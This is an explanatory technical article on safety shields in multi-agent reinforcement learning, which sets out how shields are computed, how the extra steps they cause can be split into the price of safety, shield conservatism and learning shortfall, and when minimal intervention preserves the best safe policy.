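# Coordination overhead in safe multi-agent reinforcement learning

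## Several learners, one environment and a shield

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in one environment, as warehouse robots or rescue drones might. Trial and error can cause harm, such as a collision between two robots. To prevent this, a designer can add a safety layer that blocks or alters the agents' actions before they reach the environment. The agents may then wait, take detours or miss moves that would have been safe. Coordination overhead is the part of the resulting loss caused by how the layer handles interaction between agents, rather than by safety itself.

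### Markov games and moving targets

Researchers usually model the setting as a Markov game. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a version with six parts:

- a finite set of *n* agents;
- a finite set of states, where a state might record the position of every robot;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that one action from each agent makes up a joint action *a* = (*a*¹, …, *a*ⁿ);
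- a transition function, which gives the probability that joint action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function for each agent, which depends on the whole joint action and not only on that agent's share of it;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

At every step, all agents choose their actions at the same time, the environment moves to a new state, and each agent receives its reward. An agent's discounted return is the sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. Delaying a positive reward therefore lowers the return whenever γ is below 1, even in a game with no penalty per step.

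A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action, and the joint policy is all the agents' policies together. In cooperative problems, a single number measures the whole team's performance. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the expected discounted sum of all the agents' rewards. In its definition, each agent draws its action separately once the state is known, so two agents cannot use a shared coin toss to decide who goes first. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have nearly ten million.

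Learning in such a game is hard because the other agents are learning too. Suppose a robot finds that it does best to wait at a doorway, because the other robot always rushes through. After a few collisions, the other robot learns to wait as well. The first robot has changed nothing, yet its policy now earns much less. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes how an agent's expected return can shift while its own policy and the rules of the environment stay fixed. This effect is called non-stationarity. The convergence proofs for single-agent learning assume that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of outcomes, which is not true here. According to *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents can enter an endless cycle of adapting to one another.

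Independent learning ignores the problem by having each agent run a single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of the environment. Such learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, but they can perform acceptably in practice. The more common approach is centralized training with decentralized execution. The algorithm may use any information during training, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but each agent then acts only on what it can observe itself. Amato (2024) writes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the idea, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a design principle that covers many algorithms. One of these is MADDPG, which trains each agent with a critic, a network that estimates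 the value of the joint action, and drops the critic at execution time. In CQ-learning, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use for pairs of agents, each agent acts independently most of the time and takes the other into account only where conflicts occur.

### Rules of the form "something bad never happens"

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains why penalizing learners for collisions doesn't guarantee safety. An exploring agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and even a trained agent that acts on its best knowledge may choose an unsafe one. A shield instead blocks unsafe actions. To do this it needs a precise rule, typically of the form "something bad never happens".

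*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, defines a safety rule as one for which every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The water level never falls below one litre" is a safety rule. So is "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", although checking it takes some memory of the past. Koenighofer and colleagues add "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes", because after 30 minutes the drone has either met the deadline or missed it. "The drone reaches the target eventually" is not a safety rule, because however late the drone is, it might still arrive.

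Two robots that never move satisfy every rule against collisions. A proof that a shield enforces such a rule therefore does not show how long the robots will take to arrive, or whether they will arrive at all.

Designers commonly write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "next" and "always". For example, □¬*unsafe* means "at every step, not unsafe". Standard methods translate a safety formula into a small automaton that reads the run step by step and moves to an error state if the run violates the formula.

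### Computing the shield from a game

Besides the rule, the designer needs a model of the environment. The model can be coarse and leave out the agents' targets and rewards, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do that affects safety. The model and the rule together define a two-player safety game. One player controls all the agents, so each of its moves is a joint action. The other player controls everything else, such as the wind or passing vehicles. The designer treats this player as an opponent to plan for the worst case. The agents' side wins if the game stays in safe states forever.

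Being in a safe state now is not enough to win. A car that is ten metres from a cliff at full speed has not crashed, but it is going to. To find the states from which the agents can really stay safe, the computation prunes:

1. Start with *W*₀, the set of all safe states.
2. Remove every state in which no action of the agents keeps the game inside *W*₀ against all moves of the environment. Call what remains *W*₁.
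3. Do the same again with *W*₁ in place of *W*₀, because some of its states may have depended on states that have just gone. In general, *W*ₖ₊₁ contains those states of *W*ₖ from which some action is certain to lead back into *W*ₖ.
4. Stop when a round removes nothing.

The procedure must end, since there are finitely many states and every round but the last removes at least one. The remaining states form the winning region. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same computation in terms of the states removed. They start with the unsafe states and add "dangerous" ones until the set stops growing, which takes time linear in the size of the game graph. Their example is a delivery drone flying among buildings in a south-westerly wind. In one cell next to a building, the wind can push the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east. The first round removes that cell, and later rounds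 remove cells two and three steps from a collision.

The winning region determines the shield, which allows an action exactly when the next state is certain to lie in the region. By construction, every state in the region has at least one such action. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a tank that holds 100 litres, where water flows in at up to two litres a second and a valve, once switched, must keep its setting for three seconds. Their shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The tank would not overflow immediately, but it would after three seconds of full inflow with no outflow.

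The shield's guarantee no longer applies if the real environment makes a move that the model rules out. If planning for the worst case would forbid nearly every action, a designer can settle for a probabilistic shield, which permits an action if the risk of a later violation stays below a chosen threshold.

### Masking and replacing

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. With masking, it acts before the choice and gives the agent a set of permitted actions. With replacement, it acts after the choice, passing on a safe action unchanged and replacing an unsafe one with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shields; newer papers call them pre-shields and post-shields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write both as functions. A pre-shield takes the state *s* and returns a set of actions.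 A post-shield takes the state and the chosen action *a*, and returns *a* if it is safe and a substitute *f*(*s*, *a*) if it is not. The designer chooses *f*, which may simply return "brake" or may select the safe action with the highest estimated value.

Masking leaves the final decision with the learner, but it only works smoothly with algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. Replacement works with almost any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. The difficulty with replacement is deciding which action to credit with the reward when the environment executes a different action from the one the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward that the substitute produced. Under either scheme, the trained agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

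### Two agents in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues explain their shields with a corridor of six cells in a row. A blue agent stands in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4, to its right. Each can move left, move right or stay. An agent earns 10 for reaching either end and loses 1 for colliding with the other agent.

Three actions each make nine joint actions. With the blue agent's action first, three of the nine are unsafe in this position:

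| Joint action (blue, orange) | What would happen |
|---|---|
| (stay, left) | Orange moves into blue's cell |
| (right, stay) | Blue moves into orange's cell |
| (right, left) | The two run into each other as they try to swap cells |

If blue stands on the right of orange, the mirror images (stay, right), (left, stay) and (left, right) are unsafe. The safety rule forbids all six pairs in their respective positions, and it also forbids any state in which both agents occupy one cell. The same-cell condition matters when exactly one empty cell separates the agents, because (right, left) can take both into that cell. The shield blocks that move because the resulting state lies outside the winning region.

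Two agents can be placed in the corridor's six cells in 36 ways, 30 of which put them in different cells. From each of these 30 positions, (stay, stay) is safe and leaves the agents where they are. The first round of pruning therefore removes nothing, and the winning region is the whole set of collision-free positions. If the agents were vehicles that needed some distance to brake, pruning would remove states in which they are too close together to stop in time.

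Suppose that blue chooses to stay and orange chooses to move left. The shield receives (stay, left), finds that it leads to a collision, and sends (stay, stay) to the environment instead. Orange also receives a punishment of −1, so that it can learn that its choice was unsafe. Blue's action is unchanged, in keeping with the principle of minimal intervention, under which a shield acts only when necessary and changes as little as possible. The joint action (left, left) would also satisfy this principle, since it changes only one agent's action and is safe because blue would leave cell 3 as orange entered it. Orange would then get its move instead of losing a step, but blue would have to make a move it did not choose. The shield never intervenes if blue heads for the left end and orange heads for the right.

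The shield in this example is centralized, meaning that one component checks the whole joint action against the joint state. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of agents. Factored shields divide up the state space instead, so one might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6, each checking the actions of whichever agents are in its cells. A local shield restricts a single agent's actions without information about what the others choose. Designers can build local shields by splitting a centralized shield into per-agent filters. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reviews work on this approach.

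### Learning curves and step counts

Researchers mostly report the results of shield experiments in two forms. One is the learning curve, which plots the reward that agents collect in an episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish) against the number of episodes they have trained for. Because learning involves chance, researchers train from scratch several times and plot the average with a band for the spread; ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use ten runs. The curve's slope shows how fast the agents learn, and the height at which it flattens shows how good their final behaviour is. A shield can affect learning speed and final behaviour separately. In one grid world that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, with a single learning robot and a moving opponent, only one of the shielded variants found the optimal path. The others settled on longer or otherwise worse routes, although the shield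 kept them from crashing.

A step count is the number of time steps the agents need to finish the task, usually measured after training and compared with the minimum possible. When each move is penalized, taking more steps also lowers the reward. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues subtract one point per valid move in their grid worlds and give 100 for reaching the target, so ten extra moves lower the reward by ten points. They also let agents take exploratory actions at a rate of 5% during evaluation, so even a perfect policy would average somewhat more steps than the minimum. The step count doesn't distinguish between steps wasted because the shield held an agent back and steps wasted because an agent had not yet learned the shorter route.

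## What coordination overhead is and how to measure it

In work on shields, the term "coordination overhead" goes back to *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), which uses it for a weakness of factored shields. Neighbouring shields don't share information, so a shield may reject an agent's move across the border even though the move is safe. The agents wait, and the overhead "causes extra steps when agents interact". Xiao and colleagues give no formula for the overhead, but infer it from experiments in which agents need more steps under factored shields than under the paper's method, which merges the shields of agents that come close to one another.

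Counting extra steps requires a baseline. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*, a short companion paper (also 2023), uses the number of steps taken by agents that learn without a shield as the "ground truth". These agents may collide, so they can finish in fewer steps than any safe team. They also may not learn the best routes, so they can take many more steps than necessary. Comparing shielded agents with them therefore mixes the effect of the shield with the extra steps that safety requires and the quality of the learning algorithm.

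### Four step counts

Four step counts for one task, all from the same starting positions, keep these effects apart:

- *U* is the number of steps that the fastest joint policy takes if it ignores safety.
- *S* is the number that the fastest safe joint policy takes.
- *B* is the number that the fastest joint policy permitted by the given shield takes.
- *L* is the average number that the learners take after training, with the shield in place.

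The letters and the sum below are bookkeeping introduced here, not a standard from the literature:

*L* − *U* = (*S* − *U*) + (*B* − *S*) + (*L* − *B*)

The sum holds because *S* and *B* cancel. It is useful because, unless the shield is probabilistic, none of the three bracketed terms can be negative. Adding a safety rule only removes joint policies from those available, so *S* cannot be smaller than *U*. A shield that enforces the rule permits only safe behaviour, so *B* cannot be smaller than *S*, and learners under the shield cannot on average be faster than the fastest behaviour it permits. A probabilistic shield may permit a risky shortcut that makes *B* smaller than *S*.

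Suppose two robots have routes of five steps each, and the routes cross in a cell that both robots would enter at the same moment. If collisions don't matter, both arrive after five steps, so *U* = 5. If one robot waits for a step, nobody collides and *S* = 6. The shield is conservative, and the quickest schedule it permits takes eight steps, so *B* = 8. After training, the robots average nine steps, so *L* = 9. The four extra steps split as follows:

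| Part | Steps | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| *S* − *U* | 1 | The price of safety |
| *B* − *S* | 2 | The price of a conservative shield |
| *L* − *B* | 1 | The learning shortfall |

All four counts run until the last agent finishes, so an agent with a short route can wait for a while without adding to them. Waiting may still lower that agent's own reward. The same split works for returns, with the signs reversed because a higher return is better.

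### How much of the learning shortfall is overhead

Coordination overhead includes the reward lost because a shield is more conservative than safety requires, but not the reward lost to the safety requirement itself. The learning shortfall is harder to classify, because learners often miss the best policy even without a shield.

An exact centralized shield shows how large this ordinary shortfall is. It permits every joint action that keeps safety enforceable and blocks all others, so the fastest behaviour it permits takes *S* steps. Let *L*꜀ be the average number of steps that the same learners reach under it. Their shortfall is then *L*꜀ − *S*, and only the part of *L* − *B* above this amount comes from how the tested shield handles interaction. Adding that part to the price of a conservative shield gives

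coordination overhead = (*B* − *S*) + [(*L* − *B*) − (*L*꜀ − *S*)] = *L* − *L*꜀.

The best routes cancel out of the formula, so an experimenter can train the same algorithm under both shields, with the same amount of training and exploration, and subtract one average step count from the other. If the robots in the example average seven steps under the exact shield, they fall one step short of the best route there too, and the overhead is 9 − 7 = 2 steps. If they average six, the overhead is three. If they average eight, the conservative shield has made learning easier, perhaps by leaving fewer options to try. In that case, none of the shortfall under the conservative shield is overhead, and the one-step difference understates the two steps that the shield's restrictions add.

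ElSayed-Aly and colleagues published the numbers needed for this subtraction for two agents on four grid maps. The table uses their centralized shield in place of the exact one. All agents in the table used CQ-learning. The last two columns are differences between earlier columns.

| Map | Optimal steps | No shield | Centralized | Factored | Factored minus centralized | Factored minus no shield |
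|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 | 0.28 | −1.35 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 | 1.58 | −12.97 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 | 2.05 | 0.05 |

Agents under factored shields took between 0.28 and 2.05 more steps than agents under the centralized shield. Compared with agents without a shield, the apparent overhead is positive on some maps and negative on others, and on the MIT map factored shields seem to save 13 steps. The distance to the optimum can also be misleading. On the MIT map, agents took about 12 steps more than the optimum under factored shields, but they also took 10.38 more under the centralized shield. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns on its own, unshielded agents needed only 20.84 steps on this map and did not collide in the test. Most of the 12 steps therefore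 probably come from CQ-learning rather than from the factored shields.

*L*꜀ cannot be used for large teams. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute centralized shields for more than two agents on these maps, and Xiao and colleagues ran their grid experiments with four agents.

### Costs that go by similar names

Coordination overhead, as used here, does not include computing time. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed each of their shields within two minutes, and the step counts would be the same if the computation had taken two hours. A shield that permits the fastest safe route has no coordination overhead even if it needs a second to check each joint action, though it may be too slow for a real robot.

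Communication is also a separate kind of overhead, although some papers use the same words for it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes merging nearby shields as a way to reduce "communication overhead". But merged shields pool more information about the agents, and they are meant to reduce waiting.

Research on teams of language models uses other definitions. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines coordination cost as the total length of the agents' messages plus a synchronization cost for every round. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines coordination overhead as the percentage by which a team's computation exceeds a single agent's, and reports values from 58% to 515%. *MPAC* (2026), which presents a coordination protocol, uses a measure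 closer to waiting time. It counts the seconds an agent spends blocked by another agent, on round trips or on rework, but not the time the model takes to decide. In a single run, the protocol cut this time from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds. None of these definitions uses a best safe policy as its baseline, so their figures are not comparable with *L* − *L*꜀.

Robotics researchers had a broader measure long before. *A study of mechanisms for improving robotic group performance* (Rosenfeld, Kaminka and colleagues, 2008) adds up all the resources a robot uses to prevent and resolve conflicts with its teammates. The weighted total for robot *i* is *C*ᵢ = Σⱼ *P*ⱼ*C*ᵢʲ, where *C*ᵢʲ is the amount of resource *j* it uses and the weights *P*ⱼ add up to 1. In one experiment, the weights were 0.7 for time and 0.3 for fuel.

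Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated up to 30 robots that collected pucks for nine minutes. One group could pass through obstacles and other robots, which makes it an idealized baseline much like *U*. Among the groups that could not, ten robots that settled conflicts by having one push ahead and the other back off collected over 30 pucks on average, while ten with no avoidance method collected fewer than eight. Across the groups, time spent on coordination had an average correlation of −0.94 with the number of pucks. This time includes what any safe team would have to spend avoiding collisions, so it measures more than coordination overhead.

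### Slow convergence and low plateaus

A single test may not show whether a shield slows learning or permanently leaves the agents with a worse policy. Suppose the best safe policy takes six steps, and two teams both start at 14 steps. Team A improves at a steady rate until it reaches six steps at episode 4,000. Team B improves faster, reaches eight steps at episode 1,000 and stays there.

| Episode | Team A, mean steps | Team B, mean steps |
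|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 6 | 6 + 2 |
| 8,000 | 6 | 6 + 2 |

Team A converges slowly. Team B is stuck two steps above the best safe policy, which a reward curve would show as a low plateau. An experimenter who tested only at episode 3,000 would find that both teams take eight steps and conclude that their shields add the same overhead. Over its training, team A takes ½ × 8 × 4,000 = 16,000 more steps than the best safe policy would, and no extra steps after that. Team B takes 5,000 extra steps in its first 1,000 episodes and two in every later episode, so its total passes team A's at episode 6,500.

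Team B may have plateaued at eight steps because its shield permits nothing faster, or because its agents settled into a habit that more exploration would have broken. On a small grid with predictable moves, a computer can find out which by searching outward from the starting positions, one joint action at a time, until every agent is at its target. Searching through all joint actions gives *U*, searching through only the safe ones gives *S*, and searching through only those the shield permits gives *B*. If *B* is 8, more training cannot make team B faster.

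There is little theory on how quickly learners approach *B*. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues omit a full analysis because multi-agent algorithms generally lack convergence guarantees. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmarks, calls for more theoretical and experimental work on the question.

### What the common measures miss

Mean steps after training is the closest estimate of *L*. The 5% exploration rate in the tests by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues inflates this mean. An agent on an 18-step route would average about 18.9 steps if each random action added one step. That increase is almost a full step, on maps where the two kinds of shield differ by only one or two steps. Using the same exploration rate for both shields cancels only part of the inflation, because a random move near another agent can trigger a correction under one shield and not the other. Episodes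 that never finish are also a problem, because leaving them out hides the worst waiting and counting them at a time limit makes the mean depend on that limit.

Xiao and colleagues plot the minimum number of steps to reach the goals to indicate how good the learned policies are. The minimum is better evidence about *B* than about *L*. If agents usually need eight steps but manage six when they happen not to meet, the minimum is six, which leaves out the waiting. Minima also improve with more attempts. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, guard against such lucky results by retesting the best policy found in training, using 320 episodes instead of the usual 32.

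Researchers can measure learning speed by counting the episodes until a curve crosses a threshold, but the result depends heavily on the threshold they choose. Team B reaches a threshold of eight steps 2,000 episodes before team A, but it never reaches a threshold of seven. Smoothing also shifts the crossing, and a running average over the last 500 episodes would put team A's crossing of the eight-step line 250 episodes too late. Episodes also vary in length. A thousand nine-step episodes contain 50% more experience than a thousand six-step episodes, so a shield that makes agents wait also gives them more practice per episode. For this reason, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against steps of interaction.

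The area under the learning curve combines speed and final level in one number. *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar measure, the average return over 41 tests spread across training, along with the maximum return in any one test. Reporting both is sensible because the average depends on when training stops. It would favour team B in a run of 5,000 episodes and team A in a run of 10,000.

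The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the safety layer changes an action. It is easy to record but doesn't measure lost time. An agent that has learned not to request a forbidden move may wait at a border forever without being corrected, and under masking there are no corrections to count. The rate also falls as agents learn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which trained a single drifting car, the filter made heavy corrections early on and fewer later. Training still converged faster with the filter than without it.

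Reward can be a misleading measure of coordination overhead when it includes penalties for corrected actions, because three corrections at one point each lower it as much as three extra moves. On the MIT map, agents under the centralized and factored shields differed by only 1.58 steps, but their average rewards were 73.94 and 37.96. At one point per move, the extra steps explain less than two of the 36 points, and no agents collided with each other. Collisions with walls, at 10 points each, or penalties for corrected actions could account for the rest, but the published averages don't separate them. Penalties also change behaviour. In a simulated running task, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that larger intervention penalties made the trained agent safer but lowered its return.

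All of these measures are less reliable when they come from a small number of training runs. Xiao and colleagues average five runs. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use ten, the number that Gorsane and colleagues recommend, but the table of step counts doesn't show how much the runs varied. An average of 30 steps could come from ten runs near 30, which would suggest regular waiting, or from eight runs at 20 and two at 70, which would suggest occasional failure. Gorsane and colleagues found no proper measure of uncertainty in a third of the 75 multi-agent papers they examined. They also showed that the choice of maps can change the result. The algorithm QMIX outperformed a rival called VDN on 14 maps of a StarCraft benchmark, but the difference disappeared on six of those maps.

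*L* has a clear meaning only if the shield stays on during the test. Without the shield, agents can take routes that it would have blocked, and their step count may fall below *B* or even below *S*. A low count from such a test is evidence of a fast policy only if the agents also avoided collisions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) keeps the filter on when evaluating its agents, and contrasts this with work that phases the filter out during training.

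## When minimal intervention preserves the best safe policy

An exact centralized shield can serve as the baseline for coordination overhead only if it adds no steps beyond those that safety requires, so that *B* = *S*. The equality holds because the shield intervenes minimally, but papers on shields use "minimal" in three senses, and only one ensures that the shield preserves the best safe policy.

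### Three meanings of "minimal"

Minimal intervention predates its use in reinforcement learning. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) presents shields for hardware too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road, where the two lights must never be green together and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield corrects the controller's output "only if necessary, and as little as possible", so that the controller keeps its other useful behaviour.

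Alshiekh and colleagues applied the "only if necessary" condition to learning agents. Their shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation. This leaves every safe action unchanged, but leaves the choice of replacement for an unsafe one largely open. If both lights are green and no emergency vehicle is coming, the shield may turn either light red, or both. Their replacement shield can send any safe action, as long as it always sends the same one in the same situation.

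With several agents, "minimal" can also mean changing as few agents' actions as possible. If two robots are about to enter the same empty cell, stopping one is enough, so a shield that stops both changes one action more than necessary. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues introduced this criterion to multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2021. Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues had already used the number of agents whose actions a shield changes as one measure of its interference in *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (2019).

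In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as speed, "minimal" usually means replacing the requested action with the nearest safe one. Suppose two robots approach a junction, each requesting 2 m/s, and the safety rule limits the sum of their speeds to 3 m/s. A shield that changes the fewest agents' actions would slow one robot to 1 m/s, a distance of 1 from the requested action. A filter that minimizes distance would instead slow both to 1.5 m/s, a distance of only √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. Both intervene only because the requested speeds break the rule.

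### Why the best safe policy survives

Suppose the model is exact, so that the next states it allows after each joint action are exactly those that have some chance of occurring. Suppose also that the agents start inside the winning region *W*. The proof then has four steps:

1. **A safe joint policy never leaves *W*.** Give every unsafe state the number 0, and every other state outside *W* the number of the pruning round that removed it. From a state with number *k*, every joint action has at least one possible next state with a lower number, because otherwise round *k* would have kept the state. Whatever the agents do, the number may therefore fall at every step and reach 0 within *k* steps. A policy that might enter such a state might cause a violation, so it is not safe.
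2. **The shield blocks none of its actions.** The shield blocks a joint action only if some possible next state lies outside *W*. By step 1, a safe policy never takes such an action.
3. **Its return stays the same.** Since the shield changes nothing, the policy produces the same behaviour with the shield as without it.
4. **No shielded policy can do better.** Everything the shield lets through is safe, so no policy can earn more under the shield than the best safe policy earns.

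The best policy under the shield is therefore the best safe policy. The same argument gives *B* = *S* when applied to the fastest policy instead of the one with the highest return.

Even a small risk counts in step 1. If every possible outcome has probability at least 0.1 and the third round removed the state, the chance of a violation within three steps is at least 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A policy that takes this risk breaks a rule that forbids any violation.

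Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove a more general version for a single agent, which also covers continuous states and actions. Their "perfect" filter φ has to meet two conditions: its output φ(*s*, *a*) is always safe, and it returns *a* unchanged whenever *a* is safe. For an agent that acts through the filter, the best achievable value *V*(*s*) satisfies

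*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[*V*(*s′*)] },

where *s′* is the state that follows when the environment executes φ(*s*, *a*). The two conditions ensure that the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Taking the maximum over all proposals thus gives the same result as taking it over the safe actions alone, which is the equation for the best safe policy. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal. The result also covers imperfect learning, since a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best safe return when it runs through the same filter.

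A team under central control is mathematically a single agent whose actions are joint actions, so the same equation applies. Neither condition depends on how many agents the filter corrects or how far it moves an action. Those choices affect what happens to agents that still propose unsafe actions, but the best safe policy is available either way.

Oh and colleagues also trained a simulated car on two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling inside a square wall. One filter used simulation to check whether the car could still stop safely after each proposed action. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the trained policies matched or exceeded the returns of two methods without a filter. These results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem directly, because the filters were neural approximations and the comparison was with other learners rather than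 with the best safe return. The theorem also can't explain why the car with this filter earned more than an unfiltered one on the circling task. It probably did so because it spent less of its training on useless attempts near the wall.

### Penalties for blocked proposals

Many designers charge an agent a fixed penalty *c* whenever the shield blocks its proposal. If *J*(π) is the return that joint policy π earns under the shield before penalties, the return after penalties is

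*J*(π) − *c* × (expected discounted number of penalties).

The first term cannot exceed the best safe return, and the amount subtracted cannot be negative. The best safe policy achieves the best safe return and incurs no penalties, because it never proposes an action the shield blocks. It therefore remains the best policy for any *c* of zero or more. If the shield penalizes each agent whose action it changes, as in the design of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, the number of penalties per step varies, but the same argument holds.

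A positive penalty removes ties in reward. Without it, an agent that proposes driving into another agent and is given "stay" instead gets the same reward as an agent that proposes "stay" itself. The penalty lowers only the first agent's reward.

Penalties can still change which policy the agents find. In one grid world, only one of the shielded variants that Alshiekh and colleagues tested found the optimal path. That variant received no penalties and submitted three actions in order of preference at each step. The others either received penalties or submitted only one action per step. The shield's model was precise, so the shield allowed all of them to take the optimal path. Learners may therefore miss a policy that the shield permits, though one small map is not enough to tell how common this is.

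### What the proof takes for granted

Designers rarely have an exact model, so they use coarse ones. For these, Alshiekh and colleagues prove a weaker kind of minimal interference, in which the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does next. The real environment may not be one of those, so the shield may block safe actions. The 93-litre limit in their water tank example allows for an inflow of two litres a second. If the real inflow never exceeded one litre a second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

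A coarse model can separate agents in the same way. Suppose a shield records only which 2 × 2 block of cells each robot occupies. Two robots in the same block could be in the same cell, so the shield has to keep one of them out even when three of the four cells are free. This waiting counts as coordination overhead, because a shield with a finer map would permit the move. The opposite error is more dangerous. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot protect against a hazard that is wrongly modeled as harmless. The shield may then permit an unsafe shortcut, and *B* can fall below *S*.

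Even with a good model, finding the exact winning region may require too much computation. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard numerical method for continuous systems does not scale beyond six state dimensions, and the observations in their car tasks have 40 and 72 dimensions.

The shield must also observe the joint state. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) names as a drawback of computing enforcement at design time that every agent has to know the state of every other agent. If a shield cannot observe one arm of a junction, it has to hold a robot whenever another might be coming from that arm, even when the arm is empty.

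A shield that observes more than the agents may also help the team. If the shield observes the whole junction and the agents do not, both robots can try to cross, and the shield can stop one when necessary. The shielded team may then do better than any policy the agents could safely run on their own. The proof still holds because it defines the best safe policy as the best among those that use the full joint state.

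The proof needs a shield that permits every safe joint action. Observing the joint state does not guarantee this. For example, a shield could observe the joint state and prevent every collision by replacing every joint action with "everyone stays", but the agents would then do no work. Adalat and colleagues note that a central shield can permit every safe joint action, whereas separate permissions for each agent may exclude the best one.

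Finally, the proof relies on a rule that allows no risk at all. Under such a rule, safe steps combine freely, because any number of zero risks still adds up to zero. This is no longer true when the rule tolerates some risk. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1. Action A is the cautious choice and action B is risky, and a policy satisfies the rule if it uses B at most once. They consider three possible shields:

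| When the shield permits B | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Whenever using only A afterwards would keep the risk within the limit | The agent may use B at every step and break the rule |
| Only if the agent has not used B before | The shield enforces the rule, but has to keep track of past risks |
| Never | The shield blocks policies that use B once, although the rule allows them |

If B carried a 10% risk each time, using it at all four steps would lead to a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Koenighofer and colleagues still favour the first option for practical shields. Shields that track past risks are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, and a general ban on actions like B can leave an agent with no permitted action. The best policy under their preferred shield may therefore violate the original rule, but a ban may exclude the best policy that obeys it.

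A rule that allows no risk can lower the reward. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash over the next 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings. A shield that allowed no risk sent it all the way around, and its final reward was lower. The detour is part of the price of safety, *S* − *U*, because the strict rule excludes the shorter route. Pranger and Könighofer show a similar effect in a grid world with slippery ground and lava, where the risk threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava.

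### Safe agents that never arrive

The proof shows that the best safe policy is available, but not how long agents will take to learn it. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a single-agent algorithm that is guaranteed to converge will still converge under a shield, provided that the agent can see the shield's internal state and the shield's rule for choosing substitute actions stays fixed. This guarantee concerns the eventual result, and it does not extend to several independent learners, whose changing policies break the single-agent proofs even without a shield. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning under a filter to future work.

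In another test by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone had to avoid a second drone that the shield's model treated as hostile. The shielded learner reached a reward similar to the unshielded learner's in a fraction of the time. But the researchers warn that a shield can slow training by keeping an agent away from situations that would help it learn the task.

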